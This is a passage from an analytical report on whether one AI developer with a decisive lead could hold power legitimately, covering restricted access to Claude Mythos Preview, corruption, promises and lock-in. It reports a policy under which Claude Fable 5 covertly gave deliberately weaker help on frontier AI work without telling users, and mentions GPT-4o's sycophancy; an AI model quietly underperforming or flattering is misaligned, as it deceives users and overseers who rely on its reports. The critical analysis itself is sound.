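4. Therefore even a well-meaning project has a moral reason not to gather such power.

Cotton-Barratt allows that other reasons could outweigh this objection to a single project, and that such a project might even be the best option available. He would put more trust in people who went ahead if they fully recognised what was wrong with it. He thinks a large international coalition would be better than one company or country, but still somewhat illegitimate without the support of citizens, which a project would struggle to win during an intelligence explosion.

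He doesn't specify what makes premise 3 true. The project might violate people's rights, treat them uncooperatively, or simply behave badly. The premise isn't true of every gain in power. Someone who lifts weights for years and becomes able to beat up the neighbours hasn't wronged them, but someone who installs a cannon pointing at their houses has, even if it never fires. An AI developer is like the weightlifter at the start, when it is building a generally useful product. It becomes more like the cannon owner once it knows that its next model would leave everyone else defenceless and goes ahead without asking them. A careful developer is more likely than a careless one to know that its model would have this effect.

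A developer could gain its lead through fair sales, but that wouldn't give it the right to rule over people. Its defenders can reply that it took nothing from anyone. Robert Nozick imagined a million basketball fans who each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he thought nobody could complain about Chamberlain's $250,000, because every fan gave the money freely. Defenders can say the same of a developer with a billion subscribers, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that selling things is a legitimate way to gain influence. But the fans gave Chamberlain money, and courts and police limited what he could do with it. Someone could fairly buy every house on an island and still have no right to make its laws. The leader's AI would also leave people who never subscribed less able to defend themselves, which Chamberlain's earnings didn't do to people who skipped the games.

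In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) reported that in February 2026 Amodei said the concentration of power in AI had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that it made him uncomfortable. This counts in the companies' favour, because power gained by accident isn't stolen, but it also means that nobody chose them to hold it.

A different defence appeals to emergency. If Alice can get Beth to hospital in time only by taking Carolyn's car, most people think she may take it without asking. The philosopher Christopher Wellman uses this example to argue that a state may coerce people who never consented if that is the only way to rescue everyone from lawlessness and the burden on each of them is reasonable. By the same reasoning, if a reckless rival were months away from building something catastrophic, the cooperative leader might be justified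 in racing ahead without the world's permission.

The example also implies limits on what the leader could do. Alice has to return the car, and she can't take it merely because she drives better than Carolyn. The leader would also be declaring its own emergency, largely on evidence that only it had. The Roman Republic gave one man exceptional powers in a crisis, but another official appointed him, and his term was at most six months. A cooperative leader could accept similar terms, but it would have to do so while somebody could still enforce them.

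### Who got to use Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to everybody. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use to find and repair flaws in their systems.

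The security case for restricting the model was very good. A model that can find flaws for a software owner can also find them for an attacker, who needs only one that nobody has fixed. If everyone had received the model on the same day, many owners would have failed to fix their flaws before attackers exploited them. When Anthropic later used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, it found an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in software that volunteers often maintain in their spare time. The independent developer Simon Willison also thought the restriction was needed (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

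Anthropic's authority to draw up the list is less clear. It talked to US officials about the model, but it ran the programme and chose the partners. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. A hospital in Nairobi that used the same operating systems would benefit from the repairs, but nobody asked it whether an American bank should get the model first. However, no public body had a procedure for making the decision, so it is hard to see who else could have made it in time. The emergency defence fits quite well, because the purpose was rescue and most people lost little by waiting.

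Emergency powers should also end. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with public and private members, might eventually be best placed to do the work. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme to three tiers of access, for which security teams could apply. That widened access considerably, which is the right direction, but six months after its suggestion Anthropic was still deciding who got access.

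### Worse answers without notice

The other decision was much harder to defend. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it disclosed in a 319-page system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, that Fable would give deliberately weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable openly handed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, but the safeguards for AI development would "not be visible to the user" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). They would alter the user's prompt or adjust the model itself. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

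Researchers were furious, and the policy lasted about a day. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began telling users whenever it passed their requests to the older model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Even some people close to the company's cause were appalled. Dean Ball, then at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that the policy greatly boosted the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly.

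Anthropic did have reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation for keeping the safeguard hidden, which was that users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and would block fewer innocent requests.

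A company may refuse to help its competitors, and Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. But defending the policy as voluntary trade assumes that buyers know what they are buying. The secret version of the policy fails this test of consent, regardless of one's theory of the state. A researcher who got a deliberately poor answer had paid for a good one, and she couldn't take her business elsewhere because she didn't know anything was wrong.

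Making the restriction visible fixed that problem but didn't address a complaint from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He had said that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, so the imbalance of power would grow. This is ordinary competition if the company is slightly ahead, but if it is years ahead, as the cooperative leader would be, refusing to help anyone who might catch up removes one of the few remaining limits on its power.

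In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, computer scientist Andy Konwinski makes the more basic criticism. He cares less about whether Anthropic chose badly than about its leaders' belief that they were entitled to choose. He takes the dangers of AI seriously and considers many leaders of frontier developers thoughtful, but he doesn't accept good intentions as a substitute for a system of government. He wants a public research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier.

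He is right about the June policy, but his criticism would be too strong as a general rule, because somebody has to decide who gets a dangerous model before there is any law about it, and in April that was Anthropic. A developer needs outside approval most when the choice it considers safe is also the profitable one. Restricting Mythos Preview in April gave up sales, at least for a while, to protect strangers. Restricting AI research in June may have protected strangers too, but it also protected Anthropic's lead.

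### Which decisions to hand over

In November 2026 the argument moved from what Anthropic could decide to what its AI could decide. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, but that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI.

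Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination", however much efficiency or security it might gain (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

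Those remarks mostly don't contradict the denial. Someone can want AI to drive the ambulances and people to elect the health minister, and Raz's two conditions would support both. Amodei's 2024 suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources, based on their judgement of what to reward in people, is harder to reconcile with it. He offered this only as a possibility and thought the AI's judgements might derive from human values, but how to divide up the economy is most of what governments argue about. The distinction between tasks and government is also blurry in some cases. Choosing which tax returns to audit and ranking patients for a transplant are both tasks, but a state that handed over a thousand such tasks, one at a time, would hand over much of its governing without anyone deciding that it should.

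In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei's talk of democracy comes too late, because a legitimate process would have begun by asking whether to build the technology at all. Developers sometimes consult the public, as when about 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles for Claude, but the companies decide what to do with the answers. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in its use.

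Amodei can't easily defend building powerful AI without a public vote by pointing out that nobody voted on the printing press or the car. Requiring a referendum on every invention would have blocked many good ones, but he has written that a competent security official might describe the AI he expects as the most serious national security threat in a century, and people don't normally leave threats that serious to the inventor.

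Lovely also believes that no public would vote for AI that replaces its labour, but polling supports this only indirectly. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026, which Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, 14% were comfortable with one nearby, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. People can oppose a nearby data centre and still use AI, so the survey is weak evidence of whether Americans would accept a careful leader, and it is no evidence of whether anyone else would. Even an excellent poll would measure only acceptance, since people who answer a survey haven't authorised anything and can't withdraw their answers when they change their minds.

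### The kindly master

Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism* made famous the example of a slave whose master is kind. He never beats her or gives her an order, and she spends her days as she likes. But she can do so only because he lets her, and he could change his mind at any time, so she has good reason to watch his moods. Pettit concludes that she is unfree even though nobody interferes with her, because she is dominated. Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

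The argument carries over to the cooperative leader as follows:

1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's important choices at will and the other can't check it.
2. A cooperative leader with a decisive strategic advantage could interfere in this way with citizens and with whole states.
3. The leader's good faith makes interference less likely but doesn't remove the ability to interfere.
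4. Therefore the leader dominates those citizens and states, even if it never interferes with them.
5. People have a serious complaint against anyone who dominates them.

Premise 2 assumes either a decisive strategic advantage or a dependence that people can't escape, so a developer six months ahead of several rivals wouldn't qualify. Such dependence can change how people behave even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a newspaper runs its accounts, research and printing on the leading developer's models. The developer has never punished a critic and never would, but an editor with a story about its lobbying might still hesitate a little longer than usual before publishing. Or suppose a country of five million people relies on the developer's AI to protect its hospitals and banks from cyberattack. Its foreign minister can work out which speeches would be unwise without being warned. If the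 developer also obeys its own government, the minister has to avoid offending that government too.

Pettit objects to power that the people subject to it don't control. In his view, a state that taxes people interferes with them but doesn't dominate them if they control it together on equal terms. So a developer with a large lead could answer his objection by giving the people who depend on it some control over it, but not by being kinder to them.

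### Objections to the idea of domination

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think Pettit misdescribes the problem. They argue that people lose freedom when others prevent them from doing things, or probably would, so a power that nobody is likely to use takes away very little freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily subdue a village but only wants to live alone in the hills. The villagers are as free as they were before he came. If the cooperative leader is like the giant, the complaint against it mostly disappears.

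Pettit has replied that the slave could then make herself freer by flattering her master, since flattery makes interference less likely, and that this is absurd. Carter and Kramer have a good answer, which is that the slave may be able to go to market and may be able to stop flattering, but she can't do both, so she has lost a combination of actions open to free people. Similarly, the editor can keep the AI or publish the story, but perhaps not both. People who have to stay on good terms with the leader are therefore less free on both Pettit's account and Carter and Kramer's. Carter and Kramer's objection does defeat the claim that a power nobody fears, or has reason to fear, takes away as much freedom as a tyrant's.

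On their view, a leader would also have to be extremely reliable for decades, including under its present chiefs' successors, to count as a gentle giant. If the chance of serious interference were 1% a year, the chance of at least one case in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 3%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one.

Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit's ideal is impossible. Your neighbours could gang up on you, and if enough of them did, nobody could stop them. A police force strong enough to stop them could gang up on you instead. Any large enough coalition has this power whether or not it ever forms, so everybody is always dominated by somebody, and a government that kept the leading developer in check would be one more such coalition. If Simpson is right, it makes no sense to blame the developer for failing to provide a freedom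 that no society has had.

This seems correct as an objection to abolishing domination completely. But coalitions differ in how easily they can act. A crowd that could combine against you first has to find a plan and persuade its members, and some of them will refuse. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of going along with an abuse, independently of the others, and all of them have to agree. Five people would go ahead 59% of the time, and a hundred people about once in 38,000 times. Real people copy one another, so large groups do commit abuses, but needing many people to take part still provides some protection. If a leading developer has an obedient AI workforce, most of that protection is lost, because a handful of executives would be enough to carry out an abuse.

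Niko Kolodny argues that people object to being someone's inferior, in a lasting relationship where another person has more power or authority over them than they have in return. He doubts that unchecked power is what really bothers them. A stranger on an empty road could push you into a ditch and get away with it, and this may worry you, but he has no lasting power over you. A slave with a kind master still has a superior. Almost everyone on earth would have superiors too if a few hundred people at one developer could decide what everyone else could do.

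On this account, the complaint against the leader still holds, but the remedy is different. A panel of excellent judges who could switch off the leader's models would remove much of the unchecked power that Pettit objects to. But if the judges answered to nobody, Kolodny could say that the world had acquired a second set of superiors. He would want ordinary people to have an equal chance to influence how the panel used its power, and if the leader's reach were worldwide, that would have to include people in Nairobi.

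The leader could address some of the concern that remains after these objections. It could let the small country run the models on its own computers, under a contract that the leader can't cancel at will. The foreign minister would then have less to fear from making an unwelcome speech, though the country would still need the leader for the next model.

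## Whether good intentions would last

A country that depends on the leading developer for its next model has to care who will be running that developer in ten years, and how ten years in charge will have changed them. This report has so far assumed that the cooperative developer's good faith lasts indefinitely, which is not true of any real organisation. Its leaders could become worse people, or worse people could replace them. They could also find that keeping an old promise is no longer in their interest, or stay as decent as ever and be badly wrong.

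### How power could make decent people worse

Lord Acton remarked that power tends to corrupt, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who objects to gathering so much power in the first place, suggests how this happens. Most people want good things for others but also have some less admirable wishes. The people around them reward the good wishes and punish the less admirable ones. Because people are fairly bad at hiding what they want, it is often easier to become decent than to fake it for decades. Someone with enough power loses this outside help. Fines and snubs stop hurting, employees stop bringing bad news, and the excuses they make for each slightly dishonest step to keep their power make the next step easier.

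Cotton-Barratt thinks organisations can go wrong in the same way. He developed this account by thinking it through and asking language models about the main theories, so it is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

The best evidence that power itself changes behaviour comes from experiments that assign it at random. Outside the laboratory, people who want power are more likely to get it, so a chief executive who treats people badly may have done so before gaining power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by picking 162 leaders at random from 478 business students in Switzerland. Each leader anonymously decided how to split points worth real money with followers in the same room. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could share more generously, or take an extra 50 points at a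 total cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points at a cost of 180.

In 2019 Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues reused the design at another European university and analysed 149 leaders in *Does power corrupt the mind?*. The table shows how often leaders made a selfish choice. The first results column gives the probabilities Bendahan and colleagues estimated, and the second gives the shares Giurge and colleagues observed.

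| What the leader had | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but the extra followers did so only in the first. The effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included fourteen leaders they had left out because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders who could tell who their followers were may have behaved better. That would fit Cotton-Barratt's mechanism, but it is a guess made after seeing the results.

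Having more power in this game also partly means facing a bigger temptation. The fourth option offers three times the profit, and a leader with three followers takes only 20 points from each of them instead of 60 from one. A student who takes 150 points after declining 50 may have the same character as before and be responding to the larger reward.

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is more informative because it measured people against their own standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 of them led for fifteen rounds, and 72 of these, picked at random, received two more followers after the fifth round and the very profitable option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, only 19% of those with extra power kept to their answer for the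 last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the rest, so more than half of the leaders with very little power also broke their own standard. Participants who scored high on an honesty questionnaire started out less selfish, but there was no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power.

A few business students dividing about a hundred dollars are in a very different position from the head of an AI company. But the leaders in the game didn't risk getting caught, which Bendahan and colleagues list as a limitation because most real bosses do. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't face that risk either, so on this point the game is more like the cooperative leader's future than like an ordinary office. Hoeft and Mill studied a closer case, in which power is granted for a public purpose. They gave one player in a group the job of punishing people who didn't contribute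 to a common fund, and found that players often used the job for personal gain, whatever the conditions.

But all these games offer cash, which the cooperative leader already has plenty of. Its temptations would be subtler, such as deciding that a critic is confused or that an election could wait until the emergency is over. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that decent people reliably resist power, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a particular founder is to give in.

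Research on power in general is less gloomy. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on how much people help, give or cooperate. But the powerful behaved better than the powerless by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see what they did, and worse by 0.37 when nobody could, although the confidence interval for the second figure just includes zero.

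Cotton-Barratt's mechanism predicts this, since an audience supplies the pressure that power would otherwise remove. But the numbers may be unreliable, because only 23 of the 106 results came from settings that were clearly public or clearly private, and many of the experiments just asked people to remember a time when they had power. Several entries in the published list of results must also contain errors, because they have a minus sign next to a confidence interval that lies wholly above zero.

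Being watched has a real but small effect on how people behave. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 117 papers with 788,164 participants and found a correlation of 0.141 between being observed and behaving well, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Working for years with colleagues who can object may have a larger effect than being watched by a stranger for an hour, but nobody has tested this on people who can't be fired.

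### The case for secure power

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that Acton got the psychology wrong. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, accepts that powerful people have often behaved terribly, but blames the insecurity that has always come with power. He concludes that "secure power probably purifies". His argument runs roughly as follows:

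1. Most people wish others more good than ill.
2. Past rulers did most of their harm because they feared rivals, wanted scarce resources or had bad information.
3. Someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, more wealth than anyone could use, and honest advice on request.
4. Therefore most people in that position would treat others well, and would improve over decades of reflection.

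Step 2 explains some disasters well. In one of Herd's examples, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A competent and honest adviser would have prevented this. A little experimental evidence also suggests that complete power can bring out restraint. Giurge and colleagues mention work by Michel Handgraaf and others in which power made people more selfish, but less so when the other person was entirely powerless.

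The argument is weaker when rulers want something that abundance doesn't supply. In Belgium, Leopold II worked with a parliament and was a fairly ordinary king. In the Congo, which he ran as a private possession from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and cut off hands to make people collect rubber, and millions died. Herd replies that Leopold wanted the rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI would have no such motive. That seems right about rubber, but admiration, obedience and the pleasure of being proved right would be as scarce as ever. Herd himself lists a ruler's appetite for adulation among the dangers.

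Herd's central point is that nobody has ever held secure power. One commenter summed up his case, unkindly but accurately, as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". Without any past examples, Herd has no direct evidence for his case.

The cooperative leader in particular faces a further problem, because it wouldn't begin with secure power. It would first have to get through a period of rivals, lawsuits, foreign spies and enormous stakes, the conditions that Herd says make people worse. He admits that such a transition could be rough. The leader would then start its long period of calm with habits and excuses from the struggle, and with nobody left who could make it drop them. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome under the individuals most likely to gain control at 1% to 10%, and calls himself guardedly optimistic.

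### Ten leaders in a row

Even if power improved everyone who held it, founders eventually retire, die or are forced out by their investors. Suppose that whoever picks the next leader chooses a trustworthy person 95% of the time, independently of earlier choices. The chance that ten in a row are trustworthy is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It would be about 90% if each choice were 99% reliable, and about 35% if each were 90% reliable. Ten leaders serving seven years each would cover seventy years.

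If nobody can challenge a leader, that leader doesn't have to leave and can choose every later successor. A 40% chance of at least one bad leader in seventy years is then a 40% chance that trustworthy leadership ends for good. The same odds wouldn't worry most companies or countries, because on average only one leader in twenty would be untrustworthy, and the usual remedy is to put up with that person for a few years and choose better next time.

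The choices of successive leaders wouldn't really be independent. A careful founder would look hard for a careful successor, perhaps with the help of very good AI, and a culture of decency can outlive the people who created it. On the other hand, great power attracts people who want it, so the people who would fight to run the only superintelligence on earth would be different from those who apply to run a software company.

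Evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that dishonest people are more attracted to a job when it lets them get away with more. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang reported in 2017 that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, however, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found in 2019 that dishonest students tended to prefer the private sector. Danish officials have few chances to take bribes, so dishonest people have little to gain from a government career. By this reasoning, a cooperative AI developer in the lead could deter such people by making its top job less powerful, but would attract more of them as its lead grew.

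The best evidence on how much one person matters comes from leaders who died unexpectedly. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a consistent change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found large changes in growth in autocracies, especially where leaders faced few constraints, and no clear change in democracies. Overall, a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

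Growth is only one measure of how well a country is run, and national leaders aren't chief executives. The result also applies to good outcomes, because a leader without constraints can do unusual good as well as unusual harm. A cooperative developer with a large lead could fairly argue that constraints would have prevented some of its best decisions. But when so much depends on one person, the next choice matters far more, and a long series of such choices is likely to include a bad one.

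### When promises stop paying

The cooperative leader could promise to share its power or give it up once the danger has passed. Such promises face what economists and political scientists call the commitment problem. It arises when someone wants others to believe a promise but will later have good reason to break it, and nobody will be able to stop them.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the classic case in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). In 1672 Charles II of England stopped paying the bankers who had lent to him, and no court could make him pay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had just helped to remove a king. The Crown's debt then rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, because these limits on the king's power gave lenders more reason to expect repayment. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that the government's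 borrowing costs stayed high for decades, so the new constitution can't have reassured everyone at once. But a ruler who can't break a promise can offer a valuable assurance that an absolute ruler can't.

Daron Acemoglu generalized the point in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). In principle, a ruler whose policies make everyone poorer could agree to change them in return for a share of the gains. Acemoglu argues that such bargains often fail because there is no authority above the state to enforce them. If the ruler keeps power, he can take more than his share, and if he gives it up, the others can stop paying him.

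The second half of this argument applies even to a sincere AI developer. Its leaders might want to hand over their power but fear a trial afterwards, as in Kokotajlo's example. The next government could promise not to prosecute them, but once it was in power, nobody could hold it to that promise. Each year the leaders might honestly conclude that it wasn't yet safe to give up power.

The condition for a self-interested leader to keep a promise fits in one line. Suppose that breaking it brings a single gain *G*, after which other people can impose a loss *L* in every later period. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the leader values the next period compared with this one. The future losses add up to *δL* + *δ*²*L* + *δ*³*L* and so on, which equals *L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the promise therefore pays if

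*G* ≤ *L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

With *δ* = 0.9, the multiplier is 9. If *G* = 5 and *L* = 1, the losses are worth 9, more than the gain of 5, so the promise holds. If *L* falls to 0.5, the losses are worth only 4.5, and breaking the promise becomes the better option.

A growing lead lowers *L*, because customers run out of alternatives and staff lose their leverage. For Anthropic, *L* was still well above zero in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued its export order. With a decisive strategic advantage, *L* is practically zero. A very patient leader might have a multiplier of 99 instead of 9, but the product would still be close to zero.

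Judging a leader by its record before that point is risky, by the same arithmetic. Suppose everyone knows that *L* will stay at 1 for five more periods and then drop to zero. A selfish leader who breaks the promise now gains 5 and suffers losses worth about 3.7, for a net gain of 1.3. If it behaves perfectly for five periods and then breaks the promise, it loses nothing, and the gain is worth 5 × 0.9⁵, or about 3.0 today. Waiting is better, so the selfish leader would have the same spotless record as a sincere one. In practice a good record is still some evidence, because selfish people are often impatient and can't be sure that their lead will last, but it is weaker evidence about a leader who is both clever and confident.

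When *L* is zero, only conscience remains. Let *C* be the guilt or loss of self-respect the leader would feel from breaking the promise. A sincere leader keeps the promise as long as *G* is no bigger than *C*, and for some people *C* may be very large. Bendahan and colleagues include a similar quantity in their model of leaders and assume that it shrinks as power grows. Their results fit this assumption, although a bigger prize would explain some of them equally well. A successor may also feel much less bound by a promise someone else made.

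People do sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. George Washington left office after two terms when no law required it, and no president won a third term until Franklin Roosevelt in 1940. It is encouraging that the norm lasted more than a century, through many changes of leader. But it lasted partly because parties and voters could reject leaders who sought a third term. Ulysses Grant failed to win his party's nomination for one in 1880, and voters turned down Theodore Roosevelt in 1912.

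AI developers' promises have a much shorter history. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that worried researchers found another, safer lab. The lab would have a "voluntary responsible stage-gated scaling preparedness commitment framework policy", which its leaders could abandon if they judged the race too competitive. Anthropic did later drop its own promise about safeguards, in February 2026. It still had rivals, customers and regulators at the time, so *L* wasn't small. Its leaders presumably thought that keeping the promise would do more harm than good, which even sincere people can always come to believe.

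A leading developer that intends to keep its promises therefore has good reason to give others a way to enforce them before its lead is secure, while they can still impose a real loss on it. If it waited, everyone would depend on *C*, which outsiders can't measure.

### Mistakes made in good faith

Even if the leaders stay honest, choose excellent successors and keep every promise, they could still be wrong about something important. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Many supporters of these laws were educated reformers who thought they were reducing suffering, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in 1927. The laws lost ground without the original reformers having to change their minds, because scientists, churches, judges and legislators turned against them at different times, and because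 some states had never passed one.

A leader's mistake could last much longer if no one can challenge their power. Lock-in, where a state of affairs such as one group's rule or values becomes very hard to reverse, can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the leaders sincerely believe that AI systems can't suffer. They train their AI to treat the question as settled, and that AI then helps to train the next one, advises officials and does most of the world's research. A philosopher who disagrees can still publish a book, but the AI that summarises it for everyone else has been trained to treat it as mistaken. If the leaders are wrong, billions of AI systems might suffer, and the leaders would see no evidence that would make them reconsider. Herd gives the failure to recognise that some AIs matter morally as an example of a huge mistake that a good person might never correct.

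A founder who feared bad successors could write today's values into the AI so firmly that no later leader could change them. That would stop a tyrant from rewriting the values, but it would also stop a wiser person from correcting them. For example, a founder who locked in the best educated opinion of 1927 would have made forced sterilisation permanent.

The strongest reply is that a superintelligent AI could also advise the leader better than any past adviser, by pointing out contradictions, finding evidence the leader had missed, and putting the critics' case better than the critics do. The leader would have centuries to think, without facing elections. Herd adds that a leader who wanted flattery from a superintelligence would probably have to ask for it, and would remember having asked, whereas ordinary self-deception goes unnoticed. He expects most people who reflect for long enough to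 arrive at roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", with generous resources set aside for their own projects.

The part about advice is plausible for factual mistakes. An adviser that accurately predicts a policy's results will often stop a well-meaning leader from doing harm. It would help less with values, because leaders ask about their values only if they want the answer, and comfortable people often don't. The leader's own company would also have trained the adviser and could pass on its blind spots. Flattery is a more familiar defect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had unintentionally made the model far too agreeable. Herd acknowledges that today's models are highly sycophantic, but expects the problem to fade before AI is capable of taking over.

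Herd's prediction about where reflection leads is harder to believe. Thoughtful people have reflected for lifetimes and become Catholics, Buddhists, Marxists and libertarians, and plenty of them had honest advisers. More time might bring their views closer together, but it might also make each person's views more consistent and further from everyone else's.

A long future also doesn't guarantee that the leader will correct a mistaken value. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the leader seriously reviews the value and corrects it, and a 2% chance that the leader permanently rules out correction, for example by fixing the value in the AI or asking the adviser never to raise the subject again. These rates are invented, but the structure is realistic. The probability that correction comes first is about 5/(5 + 2), or 71%. An extra thousand years wouldn't raise it, because one of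 the two events would almost certainly have happened long before then.

If the leader cut the 2% annual risk to 0.2% by avoiding irreversible steps, the correction would come first much more often, about 96% of the time. This is the best version of the reply, but it requires the leader to refuse to settle important questions permanently, as well as to have good advice. Keeping its options open also gives the leader a respectable reason to keep its power, because power handed to other people may be impossible to get back. A sincere leader could therefore hold power for centuries while it reflected and everyone else waited for its conclusions.

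## Whether the alternatives are worse

Waiting centuries for one company to decide could be the best future available, even if it is unattractive. If superintelligence is coming anyway, people who reject the cooperative leader will get a different builder, or several competing builders, unless they can persuade everyone to stop.

### What one careful leader would offer

A leader's biggest advantage is time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when learning about dangerous AI from the available models would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 the models were worth studying. A developer with a two-year lead can use that time without anyone's agreement,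 while one that is two weeks ahead of five rivals has to persuade all five to wait. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much.

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for one of them to build a misaligned system. A commenter on Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compared building AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. If each draw carries a 5% risk of a misaligned system and the draws are independent, the risk of at least one misaligned system is 5% with one developer, 14% with three, and 26% with six.

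Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and considers an invention that would let almost anyone destroy a city, such as a way to make nuclear bombs in a microwave oven. He thought civilisation would probably not survive such an invention without far better policing and global cooperation than it has now. If advanced AI can design plagues cheaply, a single careful developer can keep that ability to itself while others prepare defences. With six developers, the least careful one determines when everyone gets it, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

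Whether the alternatives are worse also depends on who would win instead. Aschenbrenner wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", a claim that *Against racing to AGI* quotes and disputes. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers, the likely rivals, had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* both put democracies' lead at several months or more. Anthropic wants democracies to widen it to between 12 and 24 months, partly because a closer race would tempt companies and governments on both sides to skip precautions.

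Anthropic would profit from the export controls it recommends, but CAISI, not Anthropic, ran the DeepSeek test, and the danger of a dictatorship having the best AI is real enough regardless of who points it out. However, this part of the case supports a lead for democracies, which three or four American companies could hold together. Someone who wants a single developer in front still has to show that concentrating the lead would make it larger or safer.

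### One western project or several

In the Forethought essay, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared several western AGI projects with a single one, created either by merging the existing projects or by closing all but the leader. A cooperative leader could also gain its lead just by being better at research, but if its competitors were all years behind, the world would be in much the same position as with a single project. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good, but tentatively guessed that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

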